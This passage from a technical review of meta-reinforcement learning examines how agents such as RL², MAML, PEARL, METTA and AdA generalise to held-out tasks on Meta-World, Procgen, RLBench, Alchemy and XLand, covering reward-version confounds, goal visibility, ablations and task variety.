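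On ML10, success reached about 60% at closing a door, but no agent passed 12% at placing an object on a shelf. If HTrMRL did no better than these figures on those two task families, it must have averaged at least 34% on the other three to reach 35% overall, so its score did not depend on one easy family.

On ML45, the ranking of the agents changed from family to family:

| Agent | Picking from a bin | Unlocking a door |
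|---|---|---|
| HTrMRL | 30% | 30% |
| TrMRL | 0% | 60% |
| RL² | 0% | 40% |

VariBAD scored about 5% at picking from a bin. HTrMRL's average was higher, even though it includes a family of tasks on which HTrMRL did half as well as the simpler transformer.

### Two reward functions under one name

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from an undocumented change to the Meta-World benchmark software. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-World+* that new reward functions, which they call V2, had replaced the original ones, V1. The 2019 publication used V1 and the 2021 revision used V2.

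V1 uses one reward for picking up an object and placing it somewhere, and trimmed versions of that reward for the other task families. V2 uses mostly separate rewards, each of which combines several geometric conditions, such as the gripper being close to the object, into a score of up to 10. In the pick-and-place family, a step at which the task is solved earns about 1,200 under V1 and 10 under V2.

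Comparing multi-task agents can be badly misleading when some trained on V1 and others on V2. On a set of ten families, the agent MOORE had a published score of 88.7% and the agent Soft Modularization had 71.8%, but MOORE had trained on V2 and Soft Modularization on V1. The 17-point lead disappeared when McLean and colleagues ran both on V2, where MOORE scored 83.2% and Soft Modularization 84.9%.

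They then ran RL² and MAML on ML10 and ML45 under both versions, with ten training runs each. Every agent had ten episodes to adapt before its score counted. They summarised the runs with an interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the scores.

MAML did about equally well under V1 and V2, and RL² under V2 was statistically indistinguishable from it. RL² did much worse under V1. McLean and colleagues attribute this to RL² receiving the previous reward as an input, which under V1 can jump from around zero to over a thousand and is not rescaled. MAML's policy has no such input. The poor V1 result also matched the RL² score in the 2019 publication, so that earlier score was probably due more to the scale of the rewards than to RL²'s memory.

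Even under V2, test success was modest for both agents, and MAML's performance was about the same whether it trained on 10, 25 or 45 families. The difficulty of the individual families doesn't explain these results. According to McLean and colleagues, the ordinary algorithm PPO reaches roughly 90% success on at least 45 of the 50 families under V2 when it trains on one at a time for 20 million steps.

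They also comment on AMAGO-2, a 2024 transformer agent that succeeded the Amago agent Kim and colleagues tested. It improved on earlier results elsewhere, but they say its developers concentrated on ML1 instead of ML10 and ML45. AMAGO-2 therefore adds little to the evidence on held-out families.

### METTA's claim of more than 50%

*METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, October 2026) reports much higher success rates, above 50% on the held-out families of both ML10 and ML45.

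METTA is a memory-based agent whose memory is itself a small neural network. At each step, the agent computes two different vectors, $k_t$ and $v_t$, from its latest experience, which consists of the state and the previous action and reward. The memory network $f$ then takes one gradient step towards predicting the second vector from the first:

$$\mathcal M_t=\mathcal M_{t-1}-\eta_t\,\nabla_{\mathcal M}\,\tfrac12\big\lVert f_{\mathcal M_{t-1}}(k_t)-v_t\big\rVert^2 .$$

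Here $\mathcal M_t$ denotes the memory network's weights and $\eta_t$ a learned step size. The agent reads the memory by passing a third vector through the updated network. The memory network's weights therefore change at test time, but they serve the same function as RL²'s hidden state. The weights that determine how the memory learns and how the policy acts stay fixed.

METTA's memory resets at the start of each episode. To carry information over, METTA stores the memory's last output from every episode as a summary and uses attention to select the summaries relevant to the current step. The policy receives this combined context and the current state.

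Najar and colleagues compared METTA with seven agents, including RL², variBAD, TrMRL and ECET, a 2025 transformer agent that draws on earlier episodes. METTA beat all seven on the held-out task families, by up to about 40 percentage points. Every agent had the same task families, the same amount of experience and five training runs. The other agents used their default settings, which may not have suited the shared training budget, but settings alone are unlikely to explain a lead this large.

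### What METTA loses when parts of it are missing

METTA's main novelty is its memory, which learns at test time. To test whether the memory explains the high score, Najar and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the agent and evaluated it on ML10 and on PointMaze, a maze where the only reward comes at a hidden goal.

| Change to METTA | ML10, held-out families | PointMaze, held-out mazes |
|---|---|---|
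| Memory stops updating | Little change | Large drop |
| No summaries of earlier episodes | Falls to about 30% | Learns much more slowly |
| Ordinary recurrent network (GRU) as the memory | Clearly lower | Lower |
| Smaller memory with a single linear layer | Slightly lower | Much lower |
| Policy no longer receives the current state separately | Lower | Much lower |

In PointMaze the agent has to remember where it has already looked, and it did far worse without memory updates. On ML10 the updates hardly mattered. Najar and colleagues say this is because the agent can see the goal's coordinates on ML10, so it only has to recognise the task family, which is easy.

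A test of this explanation used the pushing family in ML1, with the goal hidden. In the first episode of a trial, when METTA had no earlier episodes to draw on, it succeeded far more often with memory updates than without them. Without updates, it improved over the trial but still succeeded less often after 25 episodes. Memory updates therefore help when the agent has to discover something within an episode, which ML10 with a visible goal seems to require very little.

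METTA did about as well on the held-out families when its memory never updated as it did with a working memory. Without updates, the memory's output depends only on the latest input, so the summary of each episode describes only the final step: where the gripper, the objects and the goal were, what the agent last did, and what reward it got. These summaries were the agent's only record of the past.

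The frozen memory therefore also did better on ML10 than the recurrent network, which does accumulate experience during an episode, so its advantage can't come from gathering evidence better within an episode. The difference probably comes from the kind of policy each one learned in training and how well that policy transfers to new objects and movements.

Removing the summaries of earlier episodes, however, lowered METTA's score by 20 points or more on the held-out families and barely affected the training families. This is the best evidence that METTA adapts to a new family. The agent could use the last reward in a summary to detect that an attempt had failed, and then try something else. But Najar and colleagues trained the version without summaries separately, so it may have learned a policy that transfers less well. METTA's success rate in the first episode on a held-out family would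 help decide between these explanations, because the agent has no summaries then. A rate near 50% would mean that most of the score comes from skills the agent already had, and a rate near 30% would point to learning during the trial.

In a plot of METTA's contexts on ML10, Najar and colleagues found that the contexts for test families lay close to those for related training families. This fits the idea that the agent reuses skills from training. An agent that treats a new family as a variant of a familiar one would produce this pattern, and it would succeed wherever the familiar movement works.

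### Could the agents see the goal?

Success on Meta-World usually means bringing an object to its goal, so an agent that sees both positions can learn from any training family to move the object towards the goal. In a task family it has never seen, the agent can use this general rule to determine whether a door should swing open or shut, but it still has to work out how to grip or push the door.

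Hiding the goal probably matters less on ML10 than on ML1's reaching and pushing tasks, where the goal can be anywhere in a region. According to Meta-World's descriptions, four of the five ML10 test families vary only the position of the door, drawer, lever or object to be swept, so an agent that can see the object knows where to act. The goal mainly adds the direction of movement, which distinguishes closing from opening.

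The studies disagree about whether meta-RL agents are normally shown the goal. Najar and colleagues showed it on ML10 and ML45 and hid it on ML1, which they describe as the standard convention for earlier agents. McLean and colleagues, who include several of the benchmark's original developers, write that multi-task agents see the goal but that the software replaces it with zeros in meta-RL.

The older papers do not make clear whether the agent could see the goal. Yu and colleagues say that ML1 hides it, but for ML10 and ML45 they say only that the agent is not told which task it faces. Shala and colleagues describe the tests in the same way. The safest reading is that the scores for METTA and the agents it was compared with apply to visible goals, the Meta-World+ scores apply to hidden goals, and the remaining scores could apply to either.

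Najar and colleagues showed the goal to every agent they compared, so visible goals can't explain METTA's lead over its rivals. Visible goals may well explain part of the gap between METTA's 50% and the 35% to 40% in earlier papers. METTA could score lower with hidden goals, and the memory updates might then matter on ML10 as they did in pushing.

The set-up also differs in that Najar and colleagues let the positions of objects and goals change between the episodes of a trial on ML10 and ML45. Only the task family stays the same, so each of their trials covers many tasks. An agent can't improve by remembering where the drawer was, so the only useful information it can carry from one episode to the next is about the kind of task.

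### An average over five families

With only five test families, each contributes up to 20 points to the average. An agent can score 20% by mastering one family and failing at the other four, or by succeeding a fifth of the time at all five. In *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark*, Atamuradov (2025) trained MAML on ML10 and reported an average test success of 13.2%, along with the results for each family. The table lists each result beside the most similar training family.

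| Test family | Success | Similar training family | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a door | 42% | Opening a door | 80% |
| Sweeping into a hole | 20% | Sweeping off the table | 25% |
| Opening a drawer | 4% | Closing a drawer | 55% |
| Pulling a lever | 0% | None | – |
| Placing on a shelf | 0% | None | – |

Closing a door accounts for 8.4 points of the 13.2% average across the five task families. The average over the other four is 6%. Atamuradov attributes the agent's success at closing doors to their similarity to the doors it had learned to open.

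Similarity can't be the whole explanation, because opening and closing a drawer are as closely related as opening and closing a door, yet transfer failed for the drawer. The direction of transfer may also matter. McLean and colleagues class closing a door and closing a drawer as tasks that only require force against an object, while opening a drawer also requires a grasp. An agent that has learned to open doors can therefore close one with an easier movement, but learning to close drawers doesn't require an agent to grasp one.

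In Lee and Chung's terms, this looks like a failure of the policy. More experience of the same few episodes would not fix it unless the agent happened to find a grasp.

The average also depends on how one computes it. An interquartile mean across the five families would be 7.6% instead of 13.2%, because it discards most of the influence of the door. And the five scores vary so much that, if the families were a random sample of manipulation jobs, the standard error of their average would be

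$$\frac{s}{\sqrt 5}=\frac{18.1}{\sqrt 5}\approx 8.1\ \text{points},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation between families. More training runs would not reduce it, since they only show how much the score varies between runs on the same five families. This uncertainty matters little when two agents take the same test. It matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know how an agent would do on a sixth family.

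Success rates can also hide partial learning. After one gradient step on a test family, MAML's return rose clearly for opening a drawer, where it succeeded 4% of the time, and for placing an object on a shelf, where it never succeeded. It got better at earning the rewards for approaching or holding the object without completing the task. Further gradient steps improved the return little in these two families and sometimes lowered it.

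Early in Atamuradov's training run, MAML did better on the test families than on the training families. Later, its training score kept rising while its test score levelled off and dipped slightly. RL²'s test return on the seven-by-seven grid also peaked early and then fell.

These results are better evidence of how much scores vary between task families than of how well MAML performs. Atamuradov lists eight training families, although ML10 has ten. He cut episodes to 150 steps, while Yu and colleagues used 500, and he does not say how many runs he averaged. He reports an average of 21.0% for the training families, but the individual scores he lists average 25.4%.

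### What an ML10 or ML45 score can be compared with

The table below sets out the conditions behind the main results. For Yu and colleagues it gives the highest score on each test.

| Study | Goal on ML10 and ML45 | How the agents were scored | ML10 test | ML45 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, 2021 revision | Not stated | Highest success during training, ten runs | 35.8% (RL²) | 39.9% (MAML) |
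| Shala and colleagues | Not stated | Training of 50 million steps, five runs | About 35% (HTrMRL) | About 40% (HTrMRL) |
| McLean and colleagues | Hidden | After ten episodes of adaptation, ten runs | Modest | Modest |
| Atamuradov | Listed among the agent's inputs | Episodes of 150 steps | 13.2% (MAML) | – |
| Najar and colleagues | Visible | Trials of 25 episodes, five runs | Over 50% (METTA) | Over 50% (METTA) |

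A score on either test measures how often an agent succeeds at five particular tasks, chosen for their similarity to its training tasks, after whatever practice the study allowed. Reporting the adaptation gain as well would help separate skills that carry over unchanged from what the agent learns during the trial.

Comparing agents within one study is reasonably safe if they all used the same rewards and saw the same inputs, but comparing agents from different studies is not. On the same five ML10 test families, MAML scored 31.6% in Yu and colleagues' study and 13.2% in Atamuradov's. That 18-point difference is more than four times the difference between RL² and MAML in the 2021 revision.

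METTA's average above 50% stands out even without comparison to other studies, because it requires some success on at least three of the five families. Two families can contribute at most 40 points. METTA's lead over the agents that Najar and colleagues ran alongside it is also good evidence that it is a better agent when goals are visible. But its lead of about 15 points over the 2021 RL² can't be taken as five years of progress on unfamiliar tasks, because that RL² may have been run with the goal hidden.

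## What did tests with images, games and hidden rules show?

In Meta-World, the agent receives the positions of the gripper and the objects as numbers. An agent that learns from camera images or game screens has to work out positions from the picture, so it may score low on a new task only because it misread the picture. Many games also give no reward until the end. Three studies from 2020 to 2022 tested meta-RL agents under these conditions, and one also tested a version of its game without images, which helps to separate the causes of a low score.

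### Coins, keys and too few levels

Alver and Precup (2020), in *A Brief Look at Generalization in Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, used two games from Procgen, a collection of video games that can generate any number of levels. In Heist, the agent collects keys, opens doors and takes a gem. In Coinrun, it gets past enemies, lava and saws to reach a coin. The original Coinrun requires no exploration, so they started the agent in the middle of the level and put the coin at the far left or the far right. The agent saw only a small area around itself. Its only reward was 10 for getting the coin or gem. An episode ended after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the agent died in Coinrun.

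Of the meta-RL agents tried, only RL² trained successfully. A variant called E-RL² performed very poorly, possibly because the reward came so late, and PEARL ran too slowly. With 100,000 training levels and two episodes per trial, RL² behaved as intended on new levels, searching in the first episode and going straight to the target in the second.

This behavior appeared only with enough training levels. Alver and Precup trained agents on sets of 10 to 100,000 levels and tested them on other levels from the same generator, with three runs each. The generalisation gap was large at 200 and 500 levels, the numbers that Procgen's developers recommend for its easy and regular modes. Closing it took as many as 10,000 levels. The gap was smaller in Heist, but only because the training scores were low too. RL² also overfitted in simplified versions where the colours stayed fixed and only the layout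 varied, so unfamiliar colours can't be the whole cause.

All these test levels are new draws from the training distribution. Ordinary RL agents need about as many levels, which suggests that much of the loss comes from difficulty playing an unfamiliar level at all, and less from a failure to adapt. The scores can't confirm this, because the agent gets a reward of 10 for the coin however long it takes to find it. An agent that remembered nothing from the first episode could still get full marks in the second by searching again.

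In a second experiment, which did involve a shift, Alver and Precup trained agents on 100,000 levels that were all easy, all hard or mixed, and tested them on mixed levels. Agents trained only on easy levels could cope with the mixed levels in Heist but not in Coinrun, where training on hard levels alone sometimes prevented learning altogether. They attribute the difference between the games to the danger of exploring, since an agent can wander without dying in Heist but may die in Coinrun before it has found anything useful to remember.

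In their 2021 paper on RL²'s hidden state, Alver and Precup say that agents can be expected to struggle with sparse rewards, because they can't update their belief about the task without a reward. In these games, however, the agent can also learn about the task from the image. An agent that reaches the right end of a Coinrun level and sees no coin there has learned that the coin is on the left. Sparse rewards also make training harder, because an agent that rarely reaches the coin gets little signal to learn from. Neither game had a version with more frequent rewards, so it is unknown how much sparse rewards hurt performance.

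### Fine-tuning as a rival to meta-training

Zhao, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, compared meta-RL with a simpler method. They trained one ordinary agent on all the training tasks together and then continued training it on the test task, which is called fine-tuning. Its rivals were RL², PEARL and Reptile, a gradient-based agent similar to MAML. Reptile takes $k$ ordinary training steps on one task, which change its weights from $\theta$ to $\theta_k$, and then moves only part of the way towards the result:

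$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\epsilon\,(\theta_k-\theta).$$

Over many tasks, this is meant to find weights from which a few further steps are enough for any of them.

The comparison's three benchmarks included RLBench, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks with camera images and sparse rewards, and Atari, a collection of old video games with little in common.

| Benchmark | Training tasks | Test tasks | Meta-RL agents | Experience at test time |
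|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procgen (Coinrun) | 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels | 20 new levels | Reptile, RL² | 2 million steps per level |
| RLBench | 10 tasks, with 5 demonstrations each | 1 held-out task, in five different splits | Reptile, PEARL | Own attempts, plus 0, 1 or 2 demonstrations |
| Atari | 5 or 10 games | 5 other games | Reptile, PEARL | 100,000 steps per game |

Zhao and colleagues tested RL² only on new levels of a familiar game. They left it out of the RLBench and Atari tests because it learns only from fresh experience, while the underlying algorithms for those tests reuse old data.

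On Coinrun, fine-tuning the multi-task agent gave the best results for every number of training levels. Reptile improved with further training but remained worse, and RL² did not improve over its 2 million steps. On RLBench without demonstrations, fine-tuning did as well as Reptile on all five held-out tasks and much better than PEARL or an agent trained from scratch. PEARL began at about the same level as the other two pretrained agents but did not improve. It also failed to adapt on Atari. Agents trained from scratch were competitive there, so pretraining on the other games had helped little.

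Zhao and colleagues plotted the test results as learning curves. The appendix to *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* gives the average reward on the Coinrun training levels, where the maximum is 10.

| Agent | 100 levels | 1,000 levels | 10,000 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task | 9.7 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| RL² | 4.7 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Reptile | 9.5 | 5.8 | 5.3 |

When trained on 1,000 or more levels, RL² played those levels about as well as the multi-task agent did, so poor training can't explain why it failed to improve on new levels. On RLBench, PEARL was somewhat behind even in training. Its success rate averaged 55% over the five splits, compared with 65% for the multi-task agent and 60% for Reptile.

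According to the appendix, the multi-task agent's success rates on the held-out RLBench tasks before any fine-tuning were 63% for pushing a button, 36% for picking up a cup, 3% for turning on a lamp, and zero for the other two. As on ML10, success varied widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show.

### Was the comparison fair to fast adapters?

If a Coinrun episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, as in Alver and Precup's version, then 2 million steps are at least 2,000 episodes, whereas RL² is meant to adapt within a handful. The agents all received the same amount of experience, but most of it is useful only to an agent that keeps changing its weights. The final scores therefore show which method is better when data on the new task is plentiful, but not which would be better after five episodes.

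The results are more informative about whether RL² and PEARL adapted at all. Both had far more experience than they should need, and neither improved. However, the tasks provided little incentive to learn to adapt. Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that an agent can tell apart from a single image, and they suspect that, as a result, PEARL's encoder never learned to extract useful information. In PEARL's original tests, by contrast, many tasks looked identical and could be told apart only through experience. Coinrun had a similar problem because the study used the ordinary version, which has no hidden coin position to discover and remember.

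Alver and Precup (2020) made the coin harder to find, and their RL² agent used its first episode to shorten its second once it had trained on enough levels. Zhao and colleagues incorrectly cite this study as showing that RL² fails to adapt even when the coin is visible from the start. The two studies are compatible if RL² learns to use its memory only when doing so earns it more reward in training.

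Two further tests in the appendix help to explain PEARL's failure. In one, agents trained to push buttons of 10 colours were tested on 5 new colours. PEARL adapted without changing its weights, although all the agents could already push some of the new buttons. In the other, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned PEARL on three of the Atari test games, and it did about as well as the other fine-tuned agents. Its weights were as good a starting point as theirs, so the fault was in adapting through the task latent. Xiong and colleagues found much the same for RL² and variBAD on simpler tasks.

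The study shows that a new meta-RL agent needs to outperform fine-tuning given the same amount of test data, preferably at several amounts, starting with a few episodes. This doesn't mean that meta-training is useless, and the study predates most of the transformer agents tested on Meta-World.

### Alchemy and its hidden chemistry

An agent can succeed in Coinrun without remembering anything. Wang, King and colleagues (2021), in *Alchemy*, designed a game that rewards an agent for working out hidden rules and then using them. (They call a run under one set of rules an "episode" and its ten parts "trials". The text below keeps to the usage of the earlier sections, so a trial has ten episodes.)

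Each episode provides three stones, twelve potions and a cauldron. A potion may change a stone's size, colour or shape, and with it the stone's value. A marker on each stone shows its value, and the agent earns the value of each stone it drops into the cauldron. The potions' effects depend on a hidden set of rules, called the chemistry, which stays the same for all ten episodes of a trial.

Every chemistry arranges the eight possible stones at the corners of a cube. If a corner has coordinates $c=(c_1,c_2,c_3)$, each either −1 or 1, then the stone's value is

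$$R(c)=\begin{cases}15 & \text{if } c_1+c_2+c_3=3,\\ c_1+c_2+c_3 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

One of the eight stones is worth 15, and the others are worth 1, −1 or −3. Each potion colour moves a stone in one direction along one axis of the cube. The six colours form three fixed pairs with opposite effects, so red always undoes green, whatever green does in that trial. Some edges of the cube may be missing, and a potion that would move a stone along a missing edge has no effect.

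An agent that has learned these regularities needs few experiments. The fixed colour pairs allow $3!\times 2^3=48$ ways to assign the six colours to the six directions, compared with $6!=720$ if the colours were unrelated. There are also 32 ways to match the stones' appearance to the corners and 109 patterns of missing edges, which gives $48\times 32\times 109=167{,}424$ chemistries.

Wang and colleagues compared two agents with memory to three hand-written policies. One agent combined a transformer with the RL algorithm V-MPO, and the other combined a recurrent network with the RL algorithm IMPALA. The first policy, a random heuristic, uses potions at random on one stone until the stone is worth 15 or the potions run out. The second, an ideal observer, keeps exact probabilities for all the chemistries and searches for the best actions within the current episode. The third searches in the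 same way but already knows the chemistry. Each score is the total for a trial, averaged over 1,000 test trials.

| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| IMPALA, 3D game | 140.2 |
| Random heuristic | 145.7 |
| V-MPO, symbolic version | 155.4 |
| V-MPO, 3D game | 156.2 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
| Planner that knows the chemistry | 288.5 |

Having to discover the chemistry lowered the ideal observer's score by only about 4 points, but V-MPO closed only about 8% of the 139-point gap between the random heuristic and the ideal observer.

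V-MPO had failed to learn to adapt at all, even to familiar tasks, so this was not a failure of extrapolation. The test chemistries came from the same generator as the training chemistries. Wang and colleagues report a billion training trials for the symbolic version, or about 6,000 for each possible chemistry, though their figure for training steps implies a tenth as many. V-MPO had therefore probably trained on most of the test chemistries many times.

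### Why V-MPO did no better than guessing

The symbolic version of Alchemy gives the agent a list of the stones' and potions' features, and the agent chooses which stone to put where. It doesn't have to interpret images or move a hand. V-MPO scored almost the same as in the 3D game, so difficulty with images or movement doesn't explain why it did so poorly.

V-MPO also gathered enough information for an ideal observer to plan well. Wang and colleagues calculated that its actions had incidentally ruled out most of the possible chemistries. But V-MPO used as many potions in its last episode as in its first, while the ideal observer used fewer as it learned. A model that ignores the potion pairs also fitted V-MPO's choices better than one that uses them.

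They then gave the agent various kinds of help:

| Help given to V-MPO | Effect in the symbolic version | Effect in the 3D game |
|---|---|---|
| The true chemistry as an input | Close to the ideal observer | Smaller gain |
| The ideal observer's belief as an input | Large gain | Smaller gain |
| The chemistry or the belief, plus symbolic observations | – | Approaches the ideal observer |
| Training to predict counts of stone features and potion colours | Approaches the ideal observer | Large gain |

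The first two rows show that V-MPO could act well once it knew the chemistry, or even just which chemistries were still possible, but it could not infer this from its own experience. Alver and Precup (2021) attribute this to Alchemy being too complex for such an agent to form an accurate belief.

The last row suggests that this is too pessimistic. The prediction targets were simple counts, such as the number of green potions on the table, and the agent needed them only in training. In the symbolic version, it came close to the ideal observer at test time without any extra information. The same network could therefore learn to infer the chemistry, although reward alone had failed to teach it. Predicting the chemistry itself helped less, probably because that is about as hard as playing well. Similarly, RL²'s network learned a better method for the 50-armed bandit from imitation than from reward.

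### A smaller agent that came close

Later in 2021, in *How to Learn and Represent Abstractions*, AlKhamissi, Srinivasan and colleagues reached a score of 272.9 on symbolic Alchemy with a much smaller agent trained on a single graphics card. The agent had a recurrent network and a separate memory of past experiments. They also changed how they presented the potions to the agent and how it chose between them.

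In the original version, the agent picks a potion by its position in a list. The second potion may be pink in one episode and orange in the next, so the same action has different effects under the same chemistry. AlKhamissi and colleagues let the agent choose a colour instead and gave it the number of potions of each colour that were left.

| Version of the agent | Score | Score with an empty memory |
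|---|---|---|
| New observations, choice by colour | 272.9 | 168.9 |
| Original observations, choice by colour | 243.8 | 171.6 |
| Original observations, choice by position | 156.3 | 156.7 |

With the original actions, the agent scored about the same as V-MPO and made no use of its memory, but with the new ones it relied heavily on memory. V-MPO's most successful training also required it to predict the counts by colour, among other things. Both results suggest that the obstacle is recognising potions by colour, which the agent must do before it can learn anything about their effects. But letting the agent choose by colour also reveals one of the rules it was supposed to discover, that potions of the same colour do the same thing, so the score of 272.9 does not count as solving the original benchmark.

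Small penalties for wasted actions, such as using a potion with no effect, also helped the agent. Without them it scored 236.1, which AlKhamissi and colleagues take as a sign that it was not exploring broadly enough in training.

In *A Model-Based Approach to Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Pinon, Delvenne and Jungers (2022) trained a transformer on a million trials of random play to predict the next observation and reward, instead of using reward-driven training. A search algorithm then used these predictions to choose actions. The resulting agent significantly outperformed V-MPO with a thousandth of the trials that Wang and colleagues report. Random play evidently contains enough information to learn how the chemistries work, at least when the agent learns by prediction.

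### Alchemy in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly used Alchemy for other purposes. In *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* (2024, revised 2025), Sawyer, Ke and colleagues gave a text version to general-purpose language models without training them on the game. Some of the models beat a heuristic with no memory, but they struggled to improve from episode to episode. They improved when prompted to summarise their observations at regular intervals, and some could then also relearn the rules after an unannounced change. Gemini 2.5 did best, followed by Claude 3.7, with GPT-4o and o4-mini last.

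The benefit of summaries resembles the V-MPO result, in that the models had the information but didn't use it until something made them put it into a convenient form. These models are no longer current, and their scores aren't comparable with V-MPO's. They weren't trained on a distribution of chemistries, so the distinction between new draws from that distribution and tasks outside it doesn't apply.

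Two other papers train transformers on Alchemy's rules, but not to play for reward. *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (2025) studies how a transformer learns chemistries with no missing edges from recorded examples. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026), an agent tries to learn as much as it can by choosing any stone and potion at each step, and a transformer predicts the outcomes. Experiments are easier here than in the original game, where the agent can use only the stones it has. Neither paper reports a score comparable with the ideal observer's 284.4.

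### Perception, exploration and task shift

V-MPO scored the same in the 3D version of Alchemy as in the symbolic version, which has no images, but images did hold it back once it knew the chemistry. In the 3D game, knowing the chemistry helped much more if the agent also received the symbolic observations or had trained to predict the counts. With that training, the symbolic observations added little. Misreading the stones therefore lowers an agent's score only if the agent knows the rules or can infer them.

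On RLBench, the vision system first finds a region of interest, then examines it closely to choose a movement. On three held-out tasks, fine-tuning only the second stage worked almost as well as fine-tuning both. This suggests that the agent could already find the right object and mainly had to learn how to handle it, which is closer to a failure of policy than of perception.

Exploration at test time is a separate issue from exploration in training. V-MPO's random use of potions revealed enough of the chemistry, so exploration at test time was not its main problem. In training, AlKhamissi and colleagues' penalties added about 37 points, while the new observations and actions added about 117. In Coinrun, both probably matter, because an agent that dies early learns little in training or at test time.

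Alchemy and the tests with different numbers of Coinrun levels did not involve task shift. RLBench and Atari did have held-out families, and PEARL failed to adapt to them after it had adapted to new button colours. The shift seems to explain this failure, but the agent could also recognise each training task at a glance, so it may not have learned to adapt from experience. A cleaner test would use a set of RLBench tasks that share the same objects, so that PEARL needs experience to tell them apart, and would train it on all but one and test it on the one left out.

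## Does training on more varied tasks reduce the loss?

An agent trained at target speeds from 0 to 2 metres per second has to extrapolate when the target is 3. If it had trained at speeds from 0 to 10, a target of 3 would be an ordinary training task. This suggests making the training distribution so broad that almost any test task falls inside it, or at least between tasks it contains.

A large number of training tasks does not guarantee this. If Lee and Chung's grid had walls added in a million different layouts but the goal stayed in the same 18 cells, the agent would have a million training tasks and still no reason to search the middle of the grid. Putting the goal there in 1% of the tasks would probably help more than varying the walls. Similarly, more training tasks shrink the overfitting term in Liu's bound but don't change the divergence between the training and test distributions.

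Training on more varied tasks could help by bringing the test task inside the training distribution. It could also make an agent better at tasks that remain outside, but measuring that effect requires testing all the agents on the same tasks, none of which can be in any agent's training distribution.

### A generator of 10⁴⁰ tasks

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, or AdA, was the most ambitious early attempt to train on a very broad distribution. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, scaled up the RL² approach, with a transformer as the memory. (They use the words "trial" and "episode" the other way round. Here a trial still consists of several episodes.)

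AdA acts in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D space. Each task combines a world, which is a layout of terrain and objects, with a game. The game has a goal, such as holding a black cube, and production rules inspired by Alchemy. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. AdA sees a first-person image and a description of the goal, and it earns reward only while the goal is satisfied.

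A program generates the single-player games as follows:

1. It picks a goal at random.
2. It adds a chain of one to four production rules that the agent must trigger in order to create the objects in the goal.
3. It adds up to ten distracting objects, along with dead-end rules that can destroy something the agent needs.
4. It hides a random part of the rules from the agent.

The possible combinations exceed 10⁴⁰. Bauer and colleagues generated a pool of 25 billion training tasks from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games. AdA trained for 100 billion steps. Each trial had one to six episodes of 10 to 40 seconds.

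The main test used 1,000 tasks from the same generator, with new worlds and with no game that appeared in the training pool. These are new draws, like the held-out speeds in PEARL's half-cheetah test, because the filter removed only games identical to training games. To put different tasks on one scale, Bauer and colleagues divided AdA's return by that of a copy that had trained further on the test tasks, which makes the copy an oracle:

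$$S_k(M)=\frac{R_k(M)}{\max_{j\le 13} R_j^{\text{oracle}}(M)}.$$

Here $R_k(M)$ is the return in the last episode of a $k$-episode trial on task $M$. A score of 1 means AdA matched the oracle's best result.

AdA's score rose with more episodes on over 80% of the test tasks, with the largest rise between the first episode and the second. A weak start doesn't explain the rise, because AdA did as well in its first episode as an agent trained only on single-episode trials, and equally well whether the trial had one episode or eight. So on tasks of this kind, AdA learned from experience within the trial, which V-MPO had failed to do in Alchemy.

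A varied pool of tasks was not enough by itself. An agent with an ordinary recurrent network did not adapt, even though its training tasks came from the same pool of 25 billion. Agents also scored much lower when tasks were sampled uniformly from the pool than when a curriculum picked tasks suited to their current ability, because most random tasks were too hard or too easy to teach them anything.

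### More tasks, or more varied parts?

Bauer and colleagues trained agents on a pool of either 200 million or 25 billion tasks. The larger pool gave higher test scores for both transformer sizes they tried, 23 million and 75 million parameters. The larger transformer gained more, and the gain was clearest at the 20th percentile, the score that an agent reached or beat on 80% of the tasks.

It seems odd that 200 million tasks should be too few, because the agents can't have trained on anything like that many. Each training run lasted 25 billion steps, and each selected task ran for 30 trials. If trial and episode lengths were evenly spread, a run covered about 1.3 million tasks. Even if every task had been as short as possible, a run could have covered only 11 million. Agents with the smaller pool would therefore rarely have met the same task twice by chance, but they met the same worlds and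 games repeatedly.

| | Smaller pool | Larger pool |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 4,000 | 50,000 |
| Games | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Possible tasks | 200 million | 25 billion |
| Estimated training tasks per world | 320 | 25 |
| Estimated training tasks per game | 25 | 2.5 |

The figures in the last two rows are approximate, because the curriculum favoured some tasks over others. They suggest that the benefit came from more varied worlds and games, and that the number of combinations mattered little. An agent that encounters a game 25 times can memorise more about it than one that encounters it two or three times. This would also explain why the larger transformer gained more from the larger pool.

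Another comparison kept the number of tasks about equal and changed their complexity. One set of agents trained in 4,000 different worlds, and the other trained in a single empty room with 5,000 starting arrangements of the objects. Both used 50,000 games. Performance in the varied worlds kept improving up to 75 million parameters, the largest transformer in this comparison, while performance in the empty room began to fall beyond 42 million. However, each set of agents was tested on tasks from its own generator and learned at first from a different teacher agent. The result therefore shows that larger models need varied training tasks to be useful, but it does not show that varied worlds prepare an agent for tasks outside them.

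With the full pool, scores rose as the transformer grew from 6 million to 265 million parameters, and they rose more steeply when the agent had more episodes to adapt. Every model in this comparison trained for the same number of steps. When Bauer and colleagues gave every model the same total computation instead, the best size was around 57 million parameters.

Most of these comparisons used only one run per setting. Across five runs of one agent, the median score had a standard deviation of at most 0.04, so chance is unlikely to explain the larger differences. A more serious limitation is that the pool-size and model-size tests all used new draws from the training distribution. They therefore show only that variety reduces overfitting, much as training on 10,000 levels closed RL²'s generalisation gap in Coinrun.

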